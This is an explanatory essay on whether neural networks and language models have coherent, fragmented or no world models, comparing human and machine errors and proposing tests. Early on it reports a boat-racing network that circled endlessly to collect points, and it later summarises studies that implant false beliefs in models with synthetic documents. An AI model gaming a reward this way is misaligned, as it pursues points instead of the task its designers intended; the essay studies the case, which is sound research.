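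Buckner finds the same bias in four criticisms of deep neural networks: that they need too much data, that they misclassify slightly altered pictures, that nobody can interpret them, and that they maximize rewards instead of learning the task. He answers each by looking more closely at people. For example, a baby who plays with a new toy for ten minutes gets at least 6,000 views of it, not just one, because people take in about 10 to 12 images per second. The brain also replays experiences during sleep, so Buckner thinks a fair count might be tens of thousands of examples.

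His answer about rewards compares a network with video game players. OpenAI trained a network on a boat-racing game, and the boat circled endlessly to collect points. Players of *Fallout 4* have spent twelve hours at a stretch building and dismantling copper statues because each statue earns a little experience, and nobody concludes that they have misunderstood the game.

But the players could presumably also explain what the game is about, and there is no such evidence that the boat's network understands it. A shared flaw removes one reason to think that a machine differs from people, but it doesn't show that the two work alike, and Buckner doesn't claim that it does. His article leaves out language, although he expects the same biases to affect judgements about it.

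Many physics students mistakenly draw an upward force on a rising coin. Someone who says that a model can't understand motion because it makes the same mistake may be comparing it with an imaginary person who never does. A fair comparison requires measuring how people score on the same questions.

### How a test can hide an ability

Millière and Rathkopf describe a related mistake, which they call auxiliary oversight. It means overlooking the possibility that a model failed because of an auxiliary factor, something that affects its performance but isn't part of the ability being tested. They distinguish three kinds of auxiliary factor.

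**Task demands** are abilities a test requires besides the one it is meant to measure. For example, asking a model whether "is" or "are" should follow "The keys to the cabinet" tests both whether it has learned the grammar and whether it can report its own predictions. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, answers to such questions matched the models' word probabilities less closely as the task became less like ordinary word prediction. A wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that the model hasn't learned the grammar.

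It can be hard to say which of a test's demands are extra. In one kind of puzzle, ABC changes to ABE, and the solver has to change MNO in the same way. The answer is MNQ, because the last letter moves two places forward. Lewis and Mitchell rearranged the alphabet, found that models did worse, and inferred that models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version requires counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which language models do badly unless they can run code.

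One could object that counting is part of this puzzle, since people also have to keep track of positions. Millière and Rathkopf suggest asking what caused the failure. If the cause lies in parts of the model that play no role when it solves such puzzles normally, counting is an extra demand. This rule is clear, but applying it may require looking inside the model.

**Limits on computation** restrict how much work a model can do before it answers. A language model that has to answer at once is like a student doing a sum without pen and paper. Millière and Rathkopf demonstrate this with an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before answering. The model had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars, "but had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". It favored "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct "glow sticks" after more, without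 any retraining.

**Interference** happens when one process inside a network disrupts another. Researchers have studied it in small networks that learn modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. In a 2022 study by Nanda and colleagues, a network developed a general method for these sums while it still held memorised answers to some of them. The memorised answers held down its scores on new sums until further training removed them.

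Millière and Rathkopf argue that a model can have an ability even when that ability doesn't determine its answer, because researchers can separate the general method from the process that interferes with it. This is their reply to the possible objection that an ability so easily disrupted is merely fragile. The reply is convincing for small networks in which researchers have found both processes. When a large model gets the tube problem wrong, however, interference is only a guess until someone finds the correct method inside the model.

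If a defender blames a model's failure on an auxiliary factor, researchers can test the excuse by naming the factor, removing it and seeing whether the failure disappears. Without some such check, a defender could excuse every failure this way.

### Giving people and models the same help

Millière and Rathkopf give an example from grammar. In the sentence "The keys that the man who the dogs like holds are rusty," each verb has to agree with its own subject, although other nouns and verbs come between "keys" and "are". In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues found that people handled difficult sentences of this kind better than language models did.

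Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, whereas the models had received no guidance. When he put a few examples in the models' prompts to make up for this, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than those the people had faced.

The examples may have taught the models something instead of revealing what they already knew. But the training people received may have taught them something too, so the comparison is still fairer than the original one. The models' earlier disadvantage therefore seems to have come largely from the test conditions. We can't infer from this result how much examples would help with physics, where a model may also have to read a diagram or calculate.

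Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons fairer: give machines the limits that people have, give people the limits that machines have, or choose a suitable version of the task for each. Buckner describes a 2019 experiment by Zhou and Firestone that took the second approach. Image-recognition networks confidently label pictures that look meaningless to people. When people had to choose from a list of labels, as the networks do, they guessed the networks' choices with high accuracy. The networks' answers had seemed bizarre partly because people, unlike the networks, can normally say that a picture shows nothing in particular.

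For the tube problem, researchers could give people the same written description that a model receives and require a one-word answer. They could also give the model a few solved problems about other moving objects, to match any practice that people get.

Fairer conditions don't always remove a difference. Firestone gives the example of Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee raised by a human family. Chimpanzees may be unable to speak because of the shape of their vocal tracts, so researchers taught Nim sign language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which makes it more reasonable to conclude that chimpanzees lack the ability to do so.

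Sometimes only part of the difference between people and models disappears. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) gave 50 people and a range of models matching instructions for a game, though people played it with graphics and models played it in text. With extended reasoning, models matched or exceeded people on inference but not on sampling.

### Methods that people don't use

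A machine may also succeed in an unfamiliar way. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a method can't be general if it differs substantially from the human one. A network that got every new sum right by a procedure no person uses would be competent at addition, unlike a program that looks up memorised sums.

People can also be wrong about which mechanisms a task requires. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) reports that some visual reasoning tasks may not require feedback mechanisms, contrary to earlier suggestions. Similarly, some linguists hold that language models have no real grammatical competence because they only predict words. In *Language Models as Models of Language*, Millière (2024) reviews evidence that the models can learn the nested structure of sentences,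 and thinks it may be premature to dismiss them.

Similar human errors can excuse a model's errors only if the model's method works. The Keplerian networks predicted orbits well without using forces, but the Manhattan network trained on shortest routes performed badly when it had to take detours. Its method didn't generalise, which is a problem whether or not people navigate the same way.

### Objection: people show their knowledge in action

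The argument that human errors excuse a model's errors depends on people and machines being alike in the relevant ways. One difference is that people who draw the wrong path for a ball can often still catch it. The best evidence for this is Smith and colleagues' pendulum experiment, although they didn't use it to argue against machines.

We do have better reasons to believe that people have a world model than that machines do. Suppose that systems with a world model fail a certain test 40% of the time, and systems without one fail it 90% of the time. If other evidence had already made you 99% sure that a person has a world model, seeing the person fail should lower your confidence to about 98%. If you were only 50% sure that a machine has one, the same failure should lower your confidence to about 31%.

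The same failure counts equally against a person and a machine, as the parity argument requires, but the conclusions differ because the other evidence about them differs. A machine could also have other evidence in its favour. Othello-GPT, for example, can't pick up a disc, but its moves changed when researchers altered its internal representation of the board.

### Objection: people's mistakes are few and predictable

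Mancoridis and colleagues argue that people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. If so, we may be able to infer a particular false belief from a person's mistake, but a model's mistake could have almost any cause.

The evidence about people is mixed. Many students share the impetus belief, but the American children in diSessa and colleagues' study answered questions about force in many different ways. Some wrong answers may also be guesses. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a way to check this in a test of everyday knowledge with two options per question. The researchers went back to 49 people, repeated the questions each had got wrong, and asked them to justify their answers. Someone who had guessed on 20 of these questions should repeat about ten of the mistakes, while someone with firm false beliefs should repeat nearly all of them.

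Researchers can do the same with models. Mistakes that recur across different wordings and related problems would be better evidence of a wrong or fragmented world model than mistakes that come and go. The objection is therefore a reason to measure how each system fails, and the results may differ between models.

### Objection: models have read the textbooks

A person who has never studied physics has an excuse for getting the coin toss wrong, but a language model has probably encountered Newton's laws thousands of times. This objection resembles the complaint that neural networks need too much data, which Buckner associates with critical reviews by Brenden Lake and colleagues and by Gary Marcus.

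Ignorance can't excuse a model's errors, but the parity argument doesn't depend on ignorance. People who have studied physics sometimes fail to use a law they know, and we don't conclude that they have no world model.

The textbooks in a model's training data matter more when the model succeeds, because it may have learned the answer from a similar example. That makes it harder to show that the model has a world model, but its failures still don't prove that it lacks one.

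### Objection: perhaps people have no model either

Someone could agree that people and machines should be judged by the same standard and draw the opposite conclusion, that perhaps people have no world model in the areas where they make mistakes. McLaren and colleagues come closest to this view, since they think people mostly answer such problems from memories of similar events.

They may be right about drawings of the tube. But the students in the pendulum experiment seem to have had a model of the ball's motion that they didn't use when drawing, so their wrong drawings could at most show that they had no model for the drawing task.

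Likewise, if a language model fails written questions about tubes, we might conclude that it doesn't use a world model to answer them. We would need more evidence to conclude that it has no model of moving objects at all.

### Explaining an error is different from accepting it

Suppose a drone flies level at 15 metres per second and releases a parcel from a height of 20 metres. Without air resistance, the parcel falls for about 2 seconds and lands about 30 metres ahead of the point of release. If a language model tells the operator that the parcel will land directly below that point, and the operator relies on the answer, the parcel will miss its target by about 30 metres. Knowing that many people make the same mistake about a bomb dropped from a plane doesn't help the operator.

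Researchers who want to find out whether a model has a world model should remove distractions and compare it with people under similar conditions. But a drone operator needs to know how often the model's predictions are accurate enough in the conditions where the drone will fly. Buckner accepts that there may be good reasons to demand more of machines than of people, and says his article deals only with fair comparison.

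A researcher can excuse a failure caused by an auxiliary factor, but an operator can't. If the model can predict how objects fall but misreads the map, the parcel still lands in the wrong place. The explanation is useful if it leads to a fix, such as typing in the coordinates or giving the model more time to reason. The operator would then need to retest the model with that fix, because a plausible explanation of the old mistake doesn't guarantee that the next prediction will be right.

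## How could one tell a fragmented world model from none at all?

A system that predicts a curved path for a ball and a straight one for water might have two partial models of motion, or none. Either case would produce inconsistent answers, so we can't tell which it is from the inconsistency alone.

Bayes' rule shows how little we learn from inconsistent answers. Suppose we start out thinking a system is equally likely to have a coherent world model, a fragmented one or none. For each kind of system, the third column gives an invented probability that it would answer a set of tube problems inconsistently.

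| World model | Probability before | Probability of inconsistent answers | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent | 0.33 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Fragmented | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| None | 0.33 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Each value in the last column is that row's product divided by 0.6, the sum of all three products. The inconsistency is strong evidence against a coherent model but barely helps distinguish a fragmented model from none. "None" becomes only 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, times as likely as "fragmented". Ten independent observations of this kind would raise that ratio to only about 3.2.

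A better test has a result that is likely under one explanation and unlikely under the other. Suppose researchers alter something inside the system and all its answers about balls change together. If this result has a 70% chance of occurring when the system has a world model, whether coherent or fragmented, and a 5% chance when it has none, then seeing it raises the probability of a fragmented model from 44% to 83%. To design such tests, we need to know what counts as a world model and as a fragment of one.

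### A definition that looks inside the network

Li and colleagues, who gave the example of the robot vacuum cleaner, define a world model by how a network's internal activity relates to the world. Their definition involves five things, shown here for the tube problem:

- *W*, the world: a ball rolls out of a curved tube.
- *X*, the input: a description or clip of the ball.
- *Z*, the network's internal activity partway through its computation.
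- *Y*, the output: the network's answer.
- *M*, a simplified image of the world: for example, the direction in which the ball is moving.

There are two ways to get from the ball to its direction. You could look at the ball and note which way it is going. Or you could give the network a description of the ball, let it process the description, and use a probe to read the direction from its activity. If the two methods agree for every ball, the activity contains a model of the ball's direction. In symbols,

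φ(*W*) = *g*(*f*₁(α(*W*)))

where φ simplifies the world, α turns the world into input, *f*₁ is the first part of the network's computation and *g* is the probe. Both φ and *g* have to be simple.

This equation is too easy to satisfy, so Li and colleagues add further conditions. One is that a world model counts as "learned" only if no equally simple function could compute *M* directly from the input. If the input lists the ball's position at two successive moments, subtracting one from the other gives the direction, so we learn little about what the network has done by finding the direction inside it. Similarly, counts of which words occur near each other contain rough information about geography, so a probe that finds a map of the world in a language model's activity doesn't prove that the model learned the map.

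A world model is "emergent" if no simple function could read *M* from the output. If a network's task is to report the ball's direction, it is unsurprising that the network represents that direction internally. It would be more interesting if the network also represented whether anything is pushing the ball.

Finally, a world model is "causal" if it affects the output. Li and colleagues illustrate this condition with a 2017 network that learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked whether a review was positive. When researchers fixed that unit at one value, the network wrote positive text, and when they fixed it at another, it wrote negative text, though the unit didn't determine each character.

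These conditions help explain why a lookup table for noughts and crosses has no interesting model of the game, even if it predicts every position. The list of moves already shows who marked which square, and the output is the board itself, so anyone could read the board from either without looking inside the program. In Othello, the board is harder to read from the moves because discs can flip.

### Partial and local models

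Few networks satisfy an equation exactly, so Li and colleagues accept a good approximation. They don't set a threshold, but they mention a study that accepted results well above chance but far from perfect. They note that a network that fits only approximately might use a world model for part of its work and miscellaneous rules of thumb for the rest, as the Othello network seems to. An approximate fit is then evidence of a world model that explains only part of what the network does.

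They also allow for a "local" world model, which works only in some situations. In a 2021 study, a language model processed text about a series of actions in a narrow setting, and its activity reflected the resulting situation. There was no evidence that this representation helped to explain the model's responses to other kinds of text. Li and colleagues speculate that local models are the most we can hope to find in general-purpose systems. In these terms, a fragmented world model is a set of local models that don't fit together.

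Behavioural definitions depend only on a system's answers. The tests of the Manhattan and Othello networks used such definitions, as does the inductive bias probe. Researchers can use some behavioural tests on commercial models whose internal activity they can't examine. But a lookup table could pass many of these tests, and interference could make a network with a good world model fail.

Li and colleagues' definition is also less demanding in that it requires a network to represent the current state of the world, but not what will happen next. A network could therefore represent the ball's position and direction as it leaves the tube and still be unable to work out the ball's path. Since the impetus belief is about what happens next, a test of the tube problem also has to cover the network's predictions.

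### A person with two maps

Philosophers have a similar problem with people whose actions don't fit any single set of beliefs. *Fragmented Models of Belief* (Egan, 2021) discusses an example that David Lewis gave in 1982. Lewis had once held three beliefs that can't all be true: that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel.

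Egan imagines asking such a person which way is north. On Nassau Street, he points across the street. On the train, he points along the tracks. To get between the street and the tracks, he walks at right angles to both. He doesn't behave like someone who thinks the town has an impossible layout, and it is hard to say how such a person would behave.

Egan therefore credits him with two consistent maps. The street and the railway both run east–west on the map he uses on the street, and both run north–south on the map he uses on the train. Each map explains part of what he does, so his inconsistency is no reason to deny that he has beliefs about the town. Philosophers call such beliefs fragmented.

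*Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo, 2019) represents fragmented beliefs with an "access table", which lists the information a person can use immediately in each kind of situation. For example, if you ask Jack where his neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives, he can tell you at once that she lives in apartment 23-H. But if you ask him who lives in 23-H, he can't remember. He has the information, but he can use it only when he is given her name.

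A later paper, *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021), replaces each entry with a set of probabilities. Someone might then be 90% confident that a ball will follow a straight path when reaching to catch it, and 20% confident when drawing the path.

A person can even use two fragments at once. In an example Egan adapts from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, a man plays expert chess while giving his classmates sincere but terrible advice about their games. The students who caught the pendulum's ball but drew its path wrongly are similar, although they did one task after the other.

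Fischer, Allen and Engelhardt (2023), in *Fragmented and conflicted*, extend the idea to everyday beliefs about vision. They use work on fragmentation and naive theories to argue that common sense may contain two conflicting ideas of how vision works.

### Could any lookup table count as fragmented?

Suppose a program answers questions about tubes from a stored list of unrelated entries. Someone could say that it has a separate fragment for each question. If we allow this, any pattern of answers counts as a fragmented world model, and the term explains nothing. Egan accepts that preventing this is an urgent problem for the theory.

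Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, thinks the usual versions of the theory can't escape this problem. His example is Magellan, who has similarly inconsistent beliefs about two streets. To predict what directions Magellan will give, we need to know which fragment is active. But Norby argues that calling a fragment "active" only means that it is guiding Magellan's behaviour. The theory then says that Magellan will act as if the streets are parallel whenever he is disposed to do so.

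Psychologists might discover what brings a belief to mind, such as how recently Magellan used it or whether something reminded him of it. Norby replies that our predictions would then rest on these conditions, so we wouldn't need fragments.

He also argues that the theory can't distinguish believing something from going along with it. If you tell me that the man with the gold tooth stole your hat, I may talk as if his tooth is gold to keep the conversation moving, even if I know it isn't. A language model that plays a student with the impetus belief might be doing something similar.

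Elga and Rayo answer the triviality problem by saying that the situations in an access table should be specific enough to account for most of what a person does, but general enough to give a systematic description.

Suppose a system answers 200 questions by choosing a straight or a curved path. If the two rules "balls curve" and "water goes straight" predict 190 of its answers, they are a much shorter description than a list of all 200, and they also predict answers to questions that nobody has asked yet. Norby is right that we need to know when each rule applies. But even if we know that the word "ball" brings a rule into use, we still need the rule itself to know what the system will predict about the ball.

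### What a fragment has to do

The objections suggest four requirements for a fragment of a world model:

1. **It covers new cases.** A list has no entry for a question that isn't on it.
2. **Identifiable cues bring it into use.** To avoid Norby's circle, researchers have to name the cues before they see the answers.
3. **It serves several tasks.** If a system predicts that a ball will curve, it should also put a cup on the curve to catch the ball.
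4. **Related answers change together when someone alters it.** This is Li and colleagues' causal condition, applied to a group of answers.

The third requirement can't apply to every task, because a fragment that guides drawing a ball's path may not guide catching the ball. But it should apply to several related tasks, such as drawing the path, picking one from a page of options and saying what forces act on the ball.

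The fourth also implies that some answers should stay the same. Egan describes a friend whose television went off in a power cut, and who then went upstairs to check email on a computer that needed the same electricity. The friend had updated beliefs about the television but not about the computer. Similarly, if a system has separate fragments for balls and water, changing what it predicts about balls should not change what it predicts about water.

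None of these requirements is enough by itself. A program that answered each new question by copying its answer to the most similarly worded old one would cover new cases, and editing one stored answer would also change its answers to similarly worded questions. To rule out such a program, researchers need questions for which the proposed fragment predicts a different answer than copying would give.

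### A test plan for the tube problem

Suppose a language model seems to have one fragment for balls, which it expects to curve, and another for water, which it expects to go straight. Researchers could test this in six steps:

1. Ask about balls leaving tubes and water leaving hoses, in many wordings and many separate conversations. Use half of the answers to write down which cues go with which path, and check this against the other half.
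2. Test the rule on problems that mix the two settings, such as a marble leaving a coiled garden hose and water leaving a C-shaped laboratory tube.
3. Ask questions that don't mention a path, such as where to put a cup to catch the ball or what forces act on it.
4. Repeat the questions with more room for reasoning, and with descriptions instead of diagrams.
5. Ask several questions in each conversation and compare the conversations, using the density-matrix test.
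6. Alter the model, through further training or by changing its internal activity, so that it gives a new answer to one ball problem. Then check its other answers.

In the second step, a model that matches wording would predict a straight path for the marble, because "garden hose" usually appears with straight paths. A model using the ball fragment would predict a curved one. If the proposed rule were no better than a coin toss, it would be right on 24 or more of 30 such problems less than once in a thousand tests.

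The last step needs a new answer that neither fragment produces, such as a path that bends the opposite way to the tube. If researchers corrected the ball's path to a straight line, they couldn't tell whether the change had spread to water, because the model already predicts a straight path for water. They would also have to check that the model hadn't learned to give the new answer to everything.

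The table gives the results to expect from each of the five possibilities.

| What is inside | Marble from a hose, water from a tube | Forces and cup positions | Same question in a new conversation | More reasoning, no diagram | After one ball answer is altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | The path that usually goes with the wording | Don't reliably fit the path | May vary | No reliable improvement | Only similarly worded answers change |
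| Fragmented | Marble curves, water goes straight | Fit the path for each | Same pattern | Same pattern | Answers about balls change, but not those about water |
| Coherent but wrong | Both curve | Fit the path | Same pattern | Same pattern | Answers about balls and water change |
| Correct but masked | Errors depend on the format, not the object | Right if the question avoids the mask | Depends on the mask | Errors disappear if this removes the mask | Answers about balls and water change |
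| Mixture of writers | Depends on the conversation | Fit the path in the same conversation | Varies | May still vary | Answers typical of one kind of writer change |

Real results may be less tidy, since a system could both have a fragmented model and misread diagrams. The steps are useful together because no two rows match in every column.

### What researchers have tested so far

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* tested the first and third requirements outside physics. The models considered 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was the werewolf, and how a social science experiment would turn out. For each case, a model answered 16 prompts asking for probabilities, decisions and bets.

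The researchers tried to explain all 16 answers with a single number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. They inferred the number from some answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, these predictions put cases in the right order about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using two numbers instead of one didn't noticeably help. The predictions also remained accurate for kinds of prompts and subject areas that the researchers had not used to fit their equations.

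The weaker models show how one belief can lead to conflicting answers. Three of the prompts amounted to the same decision:

- Act if the probability is above one third.
- Act on the basis that missing a real case is twice as bad as a false alarm.
- Take a bet that wins two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't.

A model that puts the probability at 40% should say yes to all three. The bet would gain it 0.2 points on average (0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1). But weaker models often bet only at higher probabilities, so a model might follow the first instruction and refuse the bet. Its answers would then conflict even though they came from the same belief.

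This is good evidence that capable models' answers can depend on something shared across tasks. It doesn't show how the network stores that information, and a degree of belief about one yes-or-no question is much simpler than a model of a moving ball.

Other studies have found less sharing. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (Howe and Wingate, 2026) reports that a model can learn separate internal representations of one concept if its training data presents the concept in different ways, such as in English and in Swahili. Early in training, small models learned several languages almost entirely separately. Separate representations can still agree, so this doesn't by itself make a model inconsistent, but new training could change one and not the other.

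*Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI* (2025) describes a study by Jullien and colleagues in which models had almost all the medical facts they needed but reasoned with them very badly. That knowledge fails the third requirement, at least for the reasoning tasks. The errors were highly consistent, as if the models were applying the same rule of thumb to different kinds of problem, so the models weren't simply guessing.

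*Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on synthetic documents to implant particular facts, then examined how deeply the models believed them. The original Llama model rated many of the documents as artificial, yet training on them still changed its beliefs. The trained models also rated documents about their implanted facts as more realistic than the original model did. This may be because they believed the facts, or because the text was familiar.

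*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to adopt whatever facts appeared in a marked part of the prompt. This worked better than prompting the original model, but the trained models abandoned the facts when challenged over several turns. Models trained on about 10,000 documents about a single fact held on to it more firmly. Resistance to challenge might therefore help distinguish a belief from something a model is only going along with, although people also sometimes give up beliefs under pressure.

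The clearest test of the causal condition for motion used video models, not language models. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) used a probe to find a pattern of activity associated with a ball rolling right. The researchers then added this pattern while a model generated clips in which the ball would otherwise have rolled left. They kept each clip's random starting point the same, so any reversal had to come from the added pattern. In every model they tested, adding the pattern reversed the ball's direction more often than a written prompt for rightward motion did. The models therefore use this information to generate the ball's motion. To show that it belongs to a wider model of moving objects, researchers would have to check whether adding the pattern also affects other predictions.

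None of these studies followed all the steps of the plan for a language model's answers about motion.

### Do AI agents have "implicit, fragmented" world models?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, using tools and acting on the results. In *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) claim that current agents have only "implicit, fragmented" world models. They list seven things an agent's world model should cover, including facts about the world, the effects of its tools, how its environment responds, its own abilities and what the user wants. They say that in current agents this information is usually spread across prompts, the network's weights, stored notes, tools and code, so developers find it hard to inspect or update.

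"Fragmented" here means that the information is spread across different places, which doesn't imply that its parts conflict. A delivery company could keep its maps in one office and its timetables in another and still have them agree, while a single file could contain two contradictory maps. Upreti and colleagues also count records outside the network as part of a "world model", so they use the term more broadly than Li and colleagues do. They describe one of the seven parts, knowledge of cause and effect, as largely absent, which is a different problem from fragmentation.

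The paper doesn't test the claim with its own experiment. It cites other work on agents' weaknesses, proposes ways to measure them and leaves the benchmark for later. It predicts that agents with explicit world models, which developers can inspect and update, will score higher on these measures even when they complete the same number of tasks as other agents.

One of their examples is a programming agent that corrects a symbol in a file, then overwrites the correction while fixing a second error. They attribute this to the agent having no model of its earlier edit, which would mean that part of its world model was missing. But a fragmented world model could produce the same mistake if the agent had a record of the edit and used it only when reporting its progress.

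One of their proposed tests, which gives an agent facts that contradict what it learns later, could help tell these apart. Suppose an agent's notes give a file's old location and a new message gives the current one. If the agent always uses the new location when it edits the file and the old one when it writes a summary, it has two conflicting records and uses each for a different task. Researchers could then move the file again and check whether the agent edits it at its latest location but still gives the location from its notes in summaries.
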